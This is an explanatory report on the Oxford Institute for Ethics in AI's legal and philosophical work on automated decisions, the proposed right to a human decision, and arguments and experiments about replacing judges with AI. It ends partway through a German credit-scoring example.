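# The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI on human rights, law and automated decisions

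## The Institute and the legal ideas behind its work

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute within the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. Part of its work concerns automated decisions, which a computer system makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement, such as the refusal of a loan or a welfare payment. Scholars at the Institute ask whether such decisions threaten existing rights, such as due process and the right not to suffer discrimination. Due process guarantees a fair procedure, including a hearing and reasons, before anyone decides a person's rights or interests. The scholars also ask whether people have, or should have, a right to a human decision, meaning a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means.

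Oxford announced the Institute in June 2019, after a donation from Stephen A. Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, and launched it in February 2021, according to Oxford's Philosophy Faculty. Schwarzman gave £150 million for the humanities at large. The gift founded a centre for seven humanities programmes, a new library and a concert hall, with the Institute as one occupant, according to the University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*. The first academic team consisted of seven philosophers, according to the Philosophy Faculty's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*. John Tasioulas became the first director in October 2020. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), he said that members hold established university posts and do not depend on short-term grants,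 so Oxford's philosophers accept them as "genuine peers".

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who works on ethics and the mind, took over from Tasioulas as director for a 12-month term, the Institute announced in *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. He was still director in October 2026, when the Institute held its first summit on AI and human rights, according to the agenda in its *AI and Human Rights Summit*.

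Tasioulas is a legal philosopher trained in both law and philosophy, and his best-known argument on this topic is about replacing judges with AI. Yuval Shany is an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. From 2013 to 2020 he sat on the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors one of the main human rights treaties, and he chaired it in 2018 and 2019 (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany*). He came to the Institute through its Accelerator Fellowship Programme, a five-year scheme funded by Schwarzman's foundation (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Revolutionising AI Ethics*). The University of Oxford (2025) introduced him as one of the first fellows that March. In November he published a white paper on whether the world needs an international AI bill of human rights. His own research group, which has a European Research Council grant, also helped him.

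### What makes a right a human right

International human rights law consists of the treaties, declarations and rulings that give every person rights which states must respect and protect. A shopper's right to return faulty goods is different. A court will enforce it, but it exists only under a particular country's law, a parliament can repeal it by an ordinary vote, and the duty falls on the shop. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025) lists four features that distinguish international human rights, and a possible fifth.

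Human rights are universal, meaning that people have them merely because they are human. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives strong and enforceable rights, but only to "data subjects" and only in cases with some connection to the EU.

They are also inalienable, meaning nobody can take them away from the person who holds them. A holder may still choose not to use one, as someone does with free speech by staying silent. Shany is more suspicious of laws that expressly let people consent to losing a protection. He thinks such clauses suggest a more tentative kind of right, and he points out that consent in digital settings is often a formality.

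The third feature is elevated status. Human rights often have the same rank as a country's constitution, and a government needs a strong justification to limit them or to suspend them in an emergency. A few, such as the prohibition of torture, rank so high that states cannot agree to set them aside. The fourth feature is that the duties fall on states.

The possible fifth feature is a moderate level of detail. Shany observes that the main treaties typically contain between ten and thirty substantive provisions, each on a distinct right. A provision sets out what the right covers, what the state must do, and the conditions under which the state may restrict the right, but rarely goes into technical matters.

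Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that Shany's former committee monitors, is an example of this. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference. The second gives everyone freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders and through any medium. The third allows restrictions only on the rights in the second, so the article sometimes lets a state limit what people publish, but never what they think. Although the treaty predates social media, the phrase "any other media of his choice" covers online posts. A text that named only newspapers and radio stations would have dated quickly, and a bare promise to respect free communication would have given governments very little guidance.

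These features describe existing treaties but do not explain why anyone has the rights in them. They would also make a poor test for new rights, since a newly proposed right can hardly have elevated status already. Shany's example of a recently recognised right is the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which the UN General Assembly recognised in a 2022 resolution. Such a resolution is soft law, which does not legally bind states but shapes how they read the law and what they later make binding.

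In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Windsor Castle, Tasioulas (2023) grounds a possible right to a human decision in human dignity. He bases dignity on what he calls rational autonomy, the ability to step back from one's inclinations and from custom, examine them, and choose in light of that examination. On an account like his, people could have a moral right that no treaty mentions. For Shany's purposes, that would be an argument for writing the right into law, but the legal work of doing so would still be needed.

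### How a state may lawfully limit a right

Human rights are inalienable, but a state may restrict many of them, though not all, if the restriction passes a three-part test. The restriction must have a basis in law (legality), serve an aim that can justify it (legitimate aim), and be necessary for that aim and no heavier than the aim warrants (necessity and proportionality). Under Article 19, the permitted aims are protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.

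Suppose a government orders social media companies to run software that deletes posts about a riot. If the order is a secret instruction from a minister, it fails at the first step, because people cannot know the rule that applies to them. If a published statute authorises the order, the next step is to check whether its aim is permitted. The aims listed in Article 19 include preventing further violence but not sparing the government embarrassment. The last step is to decide whether a narrower measure would work and whether the gain in public order justifies the loss of speech. Software that removes every post containing the word "riot", including news reports and warnings to neighbours, would probably fail here even if the statute and the aim were sound.

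The test is the same whether a person or a machine removes the post. According to Shany, AI changes the scope, speed and scale of a measure, because software removes speech faster than any team of human moderators and watches more people than any team of police officers. He concludes that governments may need stronger reasons to use AI for a task than to give the same task to people. This fits the third step, because whether a measure is proportionate depends partly on how many people it affects.

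### Why companies fit awkwardly

States sign human rights treaties and answer for breaking them. Private companies, which build most AI systems, are not parties to these treaties. The treaties still affect companies indirectly, because a state must protect people from each other as well as from its own officials. For example, a state must have a law against discrimination by private employers and a way to enforce it. But employees get only as much protection as the state is willing and able to provide.

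The United Nations tried to narrow the gap in 2011 with its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Shany describes this responsibility as a social expectation first, with attempts to make it law coming later. He finds that some major AI companies have adopted only very general human rights policies, which do not specify which rights apply to which products, and that these companies tend not to offer independent complaints procedures. Enforcement is also difficult because many human rights bodies rely on complaints from individual victims, and an AI system may do a little harm to each of a great many people who never learn of it. Shany judges the complaints process largely ineffective for such harms.

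He therefore suggests writing clearer international standards, getting companies to adopt them in their own policies, and having internal or external reviewers monitor the results. This may not be enough. At a discussion Shany led at King's College London in July 2025, a central question was whether a framework designed mainly to limit governments is adequate for regulating powerful private companies, as Rivers (2025) reported in *London Consultations*. Clearer standards would not by themselves make companies comply, but they would help those that want to and give critics something definite to hold the others to.

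The most recent UN text still focuses mainly on states. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council, a UN body made up of states, adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. According to Shany's summary in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the resolution calls on states to act against AI's harmful effects on human rights. It also calls for due diligence and impact assessments by both states and businesses, which are procedures for finding and dealing with such harms. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

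### One refused claim, three rights

Suppose a woman applies to a public agency for help with her rent. A computer system scores her application and rejects it, and no official looks at the file. The letter she receives says only that she does not qualify.

Due process is the most obvious problem. She had no hearing, and without reasons she cannot tell whether the system misread her income, confused her with someone else or applied the rules correctly. Shany argues that a decision looks arbitrary to the people affected when they cannot understand how the system reached it, and that it may breach duties to give reasons. The treaty rules he cites do not fit her case exactly. They prohibit arbitrary interference with privacy and arbitrary detention, and they require courts to explain their judgments. A benefits agency is not a court, so the duty to explain judgments helps her most clearly if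 she can get her case before a judge. This is one place where Shany sees an argument for stronger safeguards than the existing texts provide.

The decision may also be discriminatory. Even if the system doesn't record anyone's race, it may rely on a proxy, a seemingly neutral piece of data such as a postcode that stands in for a protected trait. If the agency's past decisions were harsher on one neighbourhood, a system that learned from them can repeat the pattern. Shany adds that discrimination can also result from data that over-represents some groups and under-represents others, and from a preference for factors that are easy to count. The claimant can't detect any of this from her refusal letter, because somebody would have to compare many decisions and she has only her own.

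That leads to her right to an effective remedy, which entitles anyone whose rights were violated to have the violation examined and corrected. Shany calls this a secondary right because it applies when another, primary right, such as equality or privacy, has been violated. Here the agency may blame the software company, which may blame the data, and the company's engineers may be unable to explain her score. The three problems compound one another, because she cannot find the discrimination without reasons for the decision, and has little to bring to a court if she cannot show evidence of it.

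Her position is fairly good in one respect, because the agency is part of the state and human rights law applies to it directly. If a private bank had used the same software to refuse her a loan, she would have to rely on whatever laws the state had passed to regulate banks. Shany notes that people may also have good reason to demand AI where it brings them benefits or compensation sooner. A claimant who waits months for an overworked official has a grievance too, so the example does not show that agencies should keep computers out of welfare.

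### Three methods and what each can establish

The Institute's work on these questions uses philosophical argument, comparison of legal texts and consultation with experts. They produce different kinds of evidence.

Tasioulas's Windsor lecture is an example of the first. He tests the principle that the right action is whatever maximises total welfare by applying it to a case. If enough Romans enjoy watching a few Christians die in the arena, the principle may require the killing. Anyone who finds that conclusion intolerable has a reason to give up or revise the principle. Such an argument can show what a position commits its holders to and provide reasons for or against a right, but it cannot show how often welfare software makes mistakes or what the law of any country says. Tasioulas does not present his own view as settled. He calls the ground "contested" and describes the Institute's mission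 as improving public discussion of AI.

Shany's white paper relies heavily on the second method. He compares instruments from the EU, the Council of Europe, the African Union, the United States, South Korea, Italy and China to find protections that recur. This is good evidence of what lawmakers and governments were prepared to put in writing. He reads the overlap as a possible sign of growing international support for certain AI rights. His caution is justified, because several of the texts are not binding and the United States has abandoned the White House text he cites. Similar wording also does not show whether officials follow it.

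Shany's third method was to consult experts, who can supply facts that no published text contains. He held four consultations with human rights centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Some participants had helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and they told him that the drafters had considered adding a detailed list of rights but dropped it as politically unfeasible. The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This encourages candour but prevents outsiders from checking how opinion was divided. Shany takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

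In *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, a short article for general readers, Shany writes that the protections he proposes "codify what people reasonably expect". Consultations with experts can support the claim that these expectations are reasonable. But invited specialists are not a sample of the public, so finding out what people actually expect would require asking them.

Neither Tasioulas's lecture nor Shany's white paper tests these rights by experiment or field study. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* lists a sociologist and several computer scientists, who come from more empirical disciplines, but it mentions no experiment or field study on due process, discrimination in automated decisions or the right to a human decision. None of the three methods can settle the factual question of whether the woman in the example would fare better with a human official,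 or with a human reviewer who checks the machine's answer.

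## Philosophical arguments about replacing judges with AI

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), asks whether AI could replace human judges without damaging the rule of law. The chapter grew out of a lecture he gave in Vienna in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, and he mainly has in mind machine learning systems that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

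He considers only AI that issues binding rulings in a judge's place, not tools that help the judge. He focuses on appeal judges, who settle what the law requires on a given set of facts. He sets aside democratic accountability, mercy, and equity (departing from a rule when applying it would cause an injustice). He thinks good judging involves all of these, but other philosophers dispute that, and his argument does not depend on them.

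### The "thin" rule of law

Philosophers disagree about how much the rule of law covers. "Thick" accounts include substantive goods such as democracy or human rights. Tasioulas prefers a "thin" account, which covers only the form of laws and the procedures for making and applying them. He takes its content from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight principles: laws must be general, public, forward-looking, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in line with them.

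Fuller called the last principle congruence, and most of the chapter is about it. If the published rule lets a café serve customers on the pavement until eleven, but a court fines the owner for serving them at half past ten, reading the rule did not help the owner.

The thin account favours Tasioulas's opponents, because machines seem likely to be good at following rules consistently. If AI judges fall short even on this account, they also fall short on most thick accounts, which usually include Fuller's principles and add more. Tasioulas also chooses the thin account because he thinks a rule of law containing every virtue of a good legal system would just be another name for justice or legitimacy.

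### The case for AI judges

The appeal of replacing judges with AI is partly practical. Tasioulas cites estimates that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and that courts have backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. AI might decide such cases faster and more cheaply. It might also decide them better, since software doesn't get tired or take bribes.

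In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a test in which a panel of expert lawyers reads judgments written by an AI system and by human judges. If the panel finds the AI's judgments at least as persuasive, Volokh would in principle let the system decide cases. For him, it is enough that the system's rulings match what legal rules require, even if it does not follow the rules as a person does, by understanding them and letting them guide the decision.

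Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, reaches a similar view in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). He uses the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that a machine can do a person's job only by copying how the person does it. He argues that the public needs decisions as good as those of human judges, and that a machine may produce them by quite different means.

Cass Sunstein, of Harvard Law School, stresses what he calls noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgments. Bias pushes judgments in one direction, whereas noise scatters them. A judge may be harsher after her football team loses, consistently harsher than her colleagues, or harsh towards one type of defendant and lenient towards another. In *Noise* (2021), Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony cite US asylum judges who were assigned applications at random. One admitted 5% of applicants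 and another 88%. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would give an applicant the same answer in January as in June. He made the case against noise at an event chaired by Tasioulas, according to a podcast listing on Chartable, *Algorithms eliminate noise and that is very good*.

Sunstein admits that an algorithm without noise can still be wrong every time. Tasioulas finds it debatable whether all noise violates the rule of law. Two burglars with indistinguishable cases might get four and six years, and the law might permit both sentences. But he again gives his opponents the benefit of the doubt and counts such differences as a failing.

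### Why the process matters

Tasioulas has some doubts about the quality of AI rulings. The training data may be unrepresentative, a case may involve facts unlike those of any earlier case, and litigants may learn which facts to hide from the system. Human judges who no longer decide cases may also lose the skill to check the machines. But better engineering could fix several of these problems, so he bases his argument on how a court reaches its decisions.

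People often care about how a decision is made as well as about the result. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to make the choice personally, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. Tasioulas dismisses the opposite view, that only results matter, as "obviously incorrect". This dismissal is quick, given that Volokh holds something close to that view. The example is also imperfect, because a court ruling, unlike a choice of partner, is always someone else's decision.

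His fuller answer starts from the purpose of the rule of law, which he thinks is mainly to serve rational autonomy, the capacity for reflective choice on which he also bases human dignity. Clear and public laws let people plan with the law in mind, and congruence stops officials from wrecking those plans afterwards. He then asks whether a decision-maker that lacks rational autonomy can fully respect it in others. He thinks AI lacks it because even a system that is very good at reaching a goal does not judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. He thinks this would also be true of the far more general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects.

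Tasioulas illustrates the difference with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor, who mostly treats slaves, learned by trial and error. He prescribes without listening or explaining, then hurries off to the next patient. The free doctor studies the causes of disease, questions the patient, explains the treatment and waits for consent. Even when both prescribe the same medicine, only the free doctor treats the patient as someone who can understand reasons. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine learning system trained on many past cases, and argues that replacing judges with such systems would damage explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

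### Explainability

Suppose the woman whose application for help with her rent was rejected by a computer now appeals, and an AI judge rules against her. Tasioulas describes four ways she could fail to find out why.

She may not get an explanation, because the company that made the system may keep the workings secret, or its own engineers may not understand them.

Even if there is an explanation of how the system turned her details into a ruling, it may be too technical for her to follow without training in machine learning.

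An explanation that she can follow may still fail to justify the ruling. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, so its answers could be right for a bad reason. Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcome of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. Its predictions may help a client decide whether to sue, but a ruling against the woman because people with her lawyer usually lose would not apply the law to her case.

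Lastly, the system might produce a good legal justification that had no influence on the ruling. Volokh accepts this possibility. He deliberately asks an AI judge only for reasons that support the result, not for the reasons it reached that result. Tasioulas calls such a justification "fool's gold". If the law did not cause the ruling, the match between them may be a coincidence, and the woman has no assurance that her arguments made a difference.

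### Answerability and reciprocity

Some AI systems might avoid these problems. Older expert systems, for example, work from rules that their designers can state in ordinary language. Tasioulas argues that even a system that avoided them would lack a human judge's ability to commit herself to the law and to a particular ruling, take responsibility for it, and answer to the person who lost. He thinks this has value even for a litigant who is sure the ruling is wrong, and that it partly explains why people want their day in court when they expect to lose.

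Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even though they know the human may make more mistakes. Dhami would prefer the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something important.

Tasioulas accepts that the people who design AI systems and choose to use them are responsible for the results, but he considers this a different kind of responsibility from a judge's. The designers answer to everyone the system affects, for a general choice they made beforehand. None of them decided the woman's case or stands behind the ruling against her. His concern is moral, separate from the legal question of who must compensate her if the system is at fault.

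Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that officials and citizens exercise the same capacity when they guide themselves by the same law. At a trial, the parties argue that they kept to the law, and the judge replies with reasons that address their arguments. A machine without rational autonomy cannot take part in this exchange. Reciprocity adds the citizen's side, but it overlaps with answerability more than the separate headings suggest. Both require a judge who can make commitments, so both arguments would fail if AI could make them.

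### Objections from real courts

Critics can reply that Tasioulas compares AI with an ideal judge, whereas real judges may not know why they ruled as they did and may write reasons afterwards to justify the ruling. He accepts that this needs investigating, but answers that explainability, answerability and reciprocity are at least possible with human judges, so people can reasonably hope for them from a judge and not from a machine. The value of that hope surely depends on how often judges fulfil it, and may be very small for an asylum seeker whose judge admits 5% of applicants.

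Tasioulas concedes that his argument does not settle whether any court should use AI. The losses he identifies must be weighed against gains in consistency, speed and cost for each proposed use, and he expects AI to be justified in some areas of law and not in others. His argument therefore does not establish a right to a human decision. Such a right would normally protect people even when replacing their judge would save money, whereas Tasioulas concludes only that replacing the judge involves a loss.

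Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, largely agrees with Tasioulas in her *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, but raises several difficulties, one of which concerns juries. A jury gives no reasons, and nobody can check whether it followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts its verdicts. She suggests that the trouble with automated decisions may be the absence of any human and moral framework rather than the lack of explanations. This is awkward for Tasioulas, who praises juries for letting ordinary citizens share in judging. He could reply that jurors reason with one another about the law and the evidence, but he would then have to admit that a trial can be fair without an explanation of the verdict.

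Stern also warns of "technology creep". Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system called VICTOR to help filter appeals by whether they raise issues that matter beyond the case at hand. In some Chinese courts, a platform called Phoenix drafts judgments for a judge to review and sign. Courts describe such tools as support, but the tools can affect who gets a hearing and the content of the ruling. If nobody knows what standards a tool applied, it is doubtful whether the decision was consistent with the published law. Tasioulas's argument against replacing judges may therefore also apply to some courts that use AI alongside judges.

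Her last point partly favours AI. Where governments put pressure on judges, their published reasons may conceal political loyalty, and a machine might do better. But a government, or the company that builds the system, could influence the machine too.

### What newer AI changes

When Tasioulas wrote, he could say that no AI tool had passed anything like Volokh's test, but that is now less clear. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots higher than human ones on key points and took some of them for human work, though this result depends heavily on the quality of the human drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found the opposite with a harder test, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The language models' answers averaged 72% for factual correctness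 and under 40% for legal reasoning, and the examiners warned that one judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models in both studies are now out of date, so the failures are weak evidence about current AI.

Language models also cast doubt on the comparison with wolves and huskies, since they write legal reasons and their rulings can respond to legal considerations. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Because the experiment varied the two features separately, the results are evidence that the law helped to cause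 the model's rulings, a causal link that Tasioulas feared would be missing.

Other experiments suggest that language models are consistent but rigid. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied much less than the humans' did. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. The finding about precedents seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's result, though the tasks were different.

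Sunstein's prediction about noise has so far held up fairly well, although language models are not noise-free in the way he describes. A panellist quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* objected that the models' design involves random and arbitrary choices. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), three families of models sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and their sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges. They were also closer to the judges' average, which the study treats as a sign of accuracy. This is a weak test, because a program that gave every offender the judges' average sentence would get a perfect score even if that average was much too harsh.

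Consistency can also spread a shared bias across every case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 legal questions about what counts as reasonable to 26 language models and to human participants. The models' answers broadly matched the humans' but were more uniform and tended to favour governments and corporations. A litigant in a dispute with a large company might therefore prefer human judges, even though their decisions vary more.

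These results strengthen the case for AI on congruence, which Tasioulas chose as the best ground for AI, but they make equity look more important. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes them as saying that human judges' ability to depart from rules that would lead to bad outcomes is a strength. Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students had in the same experiment.

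The worry about "fool's gold" also remains. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Eric Posner said that AI opinions can be hard to tell from human ones, but that it is unclear whether the stated reasons motivate the decisions. His own experiment shows that precedent affected the outcome, but not whether the written opinion reported everything else that did.

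This evidence barely affects the arguments from answerability and reciprocity, because they do not depend on how well AI performs. A system could easily pass Volokh's test and still be unable to take responsibility for a ruling. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related argument that legitimate legal interpretation requires more than producing text. To refute Tasioulas's argument, a critic would have to show that AI can commit itself to the law, or that such commitment has no value apart from the decisions it produces.

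### How fair people find AI judges

If people value a human judge for Tasioulas's reasons, this might show in what they say about fairness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with a large sample of Americans. In the first, participants read about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether the man got a hearing and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made.

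Participants found the human proceedings fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of algorithms as well as humans, and an algorithm that offered a hearing or an understandable decision could close some or all of the gap. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap had more to do with doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. Tasioulas takes the offenders' preference for human judges as a sign that people value answerability, and this finding counts against drawing that conclusion from such preferences. It does not refute him, because answerability can be valuable even if most people want human judges for other reasons, and the participants were not on trial themselves.

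Later work tested a compromise in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found in two experiments with 7,651 participants that this arrangement removed the fairness gap, even when the human barely checked the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an online experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated hybrid decisions much like human ones.

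Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. On Tasioulas's account, a judge who signs whatever the machine recommends has not really made the decision and cannot properly answer for it. Public approval is therefore a poor test of whether a court has kept the human judgment and accountability he values.

### From a value to a right

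In a February 2024 talk, Linda Eggert, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what could justify a right to a human decision (Magdalen College, *Calleva lecture on the right to a human decision*, 2024). The talk was a college event, not an Institute one, but an undated biography, Principia's *Linda Eggert*, lists her as a research associate at the Institute. OxTalks, the university's events listing, shows her speaking alongside Shany in 2022 and at an Ethics in AI Colloquium that Tasioulas hosted in 2023.

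Eggert considers three possible grounds for the right. The first is human dignity, as in Tasioulas's Windsor lecture. The second is people's desire to have their case judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, which is close to Tasioulas's concerns about explainability and answerability. The third is that the right might be part of certain democratic values and help people to exercise them. Tasioulas's chapter does not discuss democracy, so this third ground could support a right even if his argument about the rule of law failed.

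She thinks the right can be justified, but that doing so is surprisingly difficult and may give people "considerably more than we bargained for". For example, a right to a judge who grasps moral reasons would also count against human officials who apply a checklist without thinking. She also doubts that a right is always the best tool, because broader principles of justice may often achieve more. The woman refused help with her rent could use a right to a human decision to have an official look at her own file. A duty on the agency to test its system and explain every refusal would also help claimants who never think to complain.

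## The legal case for a human right to a human decision

Eggert asked what could justify a right to a human decision. Yuval Shany asks the legal question of whether governments have begun to treat it as a human right, and whether they support it with the kinds of reasons they gave for earlier human rights. He presented his answer in a paper, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, at an Institute seminar in November 2023, and summarised it the next month in a blog post, *From digital rights to international human rights*.

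### How new human rights gain acceptance

Shany found that lawmakers and campaigners have followed a pattern in arguing for new human rights. They make moral claims about why everyone should have the right and why others should have duties to respect it. They analyse a problem and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of using a new right to deal with it. They also point to broad political support across countries.

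Shany then looked for the same reasons in the preambles, drafting records and explanatory reports of laws on automated decisions. He found many moral claims. Lawmakers worry that automated decisions are arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody answers for them, and that they offend human dignity by treating people as "data shadows". They also point out that AI is spreading quickly and that its effects are uncertain, especially in police facial recognition and in tools that help judges. Evidence of political support was weaker, and Shany admitted that lawmakers tend not to claim that many nations back the right, but he expected this to change as similar laws spread. He concluded that the right was "well on its way" to recognition.

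Shany calls his criteria "mostly descriptive". They show how people have justified new human rights, not how they should. A proposed right could therefore meet them even if the arguments for it were bad. A pattern found in recognized rights also cannot predict much unless failed proposals lacked it.

### The texts Shany compares

Most of the evidence for political support comes from laws, treaties and declarations.

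| Text | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| French data law, 1978 | Bans certain decisions about human conduct that rest only on automated profiling | National law |
| EU Data Protection Directive, 1995 | Lets people opt out of automated decisions with significant effects | Replaced by the GDPR |
| African Union's Malabo Convention, 2014 | Bars significant decisions that rest only on an automated evaluation of a person | In force since June 2023, with 15 member states that year |
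| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Bars automated decisions with significant effects, with three exceptions | Binding in the EU |
| Council of Europe's Convention 108+, 2018 | Bars significant automated decisions that ignore the person's views | 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed by December 2023; still not in force in November 2025 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Lets people demand an explanation and reject a significant automated decision | National law |
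| Digital charters of Italy (2015), Spain and Portugal (2021) and the EU (2022) | Refer to a human decision or to human oversight | Soft law |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the best known of these, covers decisions with legal effects, such as refusing a pension, and decisions of similar weight, such as rejecting an online job application. A company or public body may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

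Shany notes that some of the texts provide a ban, others an opt-out or a right of appeal. A ban protects even applicants who have never heard of it. An opt-out helps only those who know beforehand that a computer will decide, and a right of appeal helps only those who challenge the result afterwards. Convention 108+ requires somebody to consider the person's views but does not expressly require a human to make the decision.

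The list could also include Canada, which requires a human to make the final decision in federal systems at the two highest impact levels, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *The right to human decision* (2026) adds Uruguay and the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that the governments endorsing such a right have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. It also includes the United States, where the federal government has since abandoned the White House text but some state consumer laws contain a similar right.

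The list spans very different political systems, but it is weak evidence that their lawmakers reached the idea independently. The French law inspired the EU directive, which the GDPR replaced, and Shany says that EU legislation strongly influenced several of the other texts.

A count also does not show whether the right protects anyone in practice. The rule in the 1995 directive applied across the EU for about two decades and would have appeared in any survey of this kind, yet *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that it was little used.

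### Which decisions need a human

Shany's 2025 white paper builds on this comparison to propose a right to a human decision. The right would cover decisions with significant consequences, such as those about immigration status, welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not trivial matters such as the content of a social media feed or who gets a special offer.

Shany also includes a computer's recommendations if people routinely treat them as decisions. Otherwise, the right would be easy to avoid. Marc Clément, a judge at the administrative court in Lyon, has warned that a public body can get around the European and French rules by having a machine "advise" the official who formally decides, according to a speech by Sir Geoffrey Vos published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024).

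Shany's proposal would allow AI in these decisions if there were effective human oversight, or an accessible appeal to a human who can genuinely reconsider the case. The agency that refused the woman help with her rent could keep its software if an official checked the result or she could get a proper review. This makes the right much cheaper to provide, but it also means that in many cases a machine could still decide first and leave the claimant to object. Shany adds a duty to tell people that AI is involved, because otherwise they would not know they had anything to object to.

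Like many human rights, this one would be subject to the three-part test for restrictions. Shany thinks cost and scale can justify automation where people reasonably expect it, as with calculating tax rates or issuing parking tickets, especially if there is a good appeal procedure.

He finds the three exceptions in Article 22 too generous for a full human right. He thinks the starting point should be the person's choice to opt out or to challenge the decision before a human. For contracts and consent, his proposal is closer to Article 22 than it sounds, because the article already entitles people to human intervention on request. It differs more where a law authorises the automated decision, since the article then requires "suitable measures" without specifying that a human must be available.

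Shany would disregard consent to AI decisions altogether in criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, because he thinks society has an interest in keeping humans closely involved in them. He would also give consent little weight where a decision could cause serious harm, partly because companies can use AI to manipulate people into agreeing. In other cases, he would respect a clear preference for AI if there were suitable safeguards. Under the exception for criminal cases, a defendant with good reason to expect prejudice from human judges could not choose a machine instead, even though the right is meant to protect defendants.

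### A right to deal with a person

In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024), Shany extends the idea to encounters in which nobody makes a formal decision, such as nursing care or tutoring. He argues that people offer one another empathy, solidarity, humour and friendship, and that being left with a machine can feel dehumanising. He also argues that someone who decides another person's fate has power over them, so giving that power to machines may suggest that machines rank above people.

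He also argues from the right to know when one is dealing with AI, which already appears in several texts. He suggests that this knowledge might be meaningless if the person cannot then ask for a human. This goes too far, because a patient who knows she is talking to a chatbot can check its advice elsewhere or keep private details to herself, even if no nurse is available.

Shany conceded in 2024 that the wider right to human interaction lacked broad political support, but the white paper combines it with the right to a human decision. The wider right would apply to sensitive encounters, such as those between doctor and patient or welfare officer and claimant, but would allow services that use both humans and AI. Routine customer complaints could remain automated. The right to human interaction is the weaker candidate by Shany's own test of political support, and combining the two may make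 the better-supported right harder to adopt.

### A refused loan under EU law

Suppose a man in Germany applies online for a loan. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, whose software estimates how likely he is to repay, and refuses him because the score is low. If he complains to the agency, it can reply that the bank made the decision. The bank can reply that one of its employees approved the refusal, so the decision was not solely automated.

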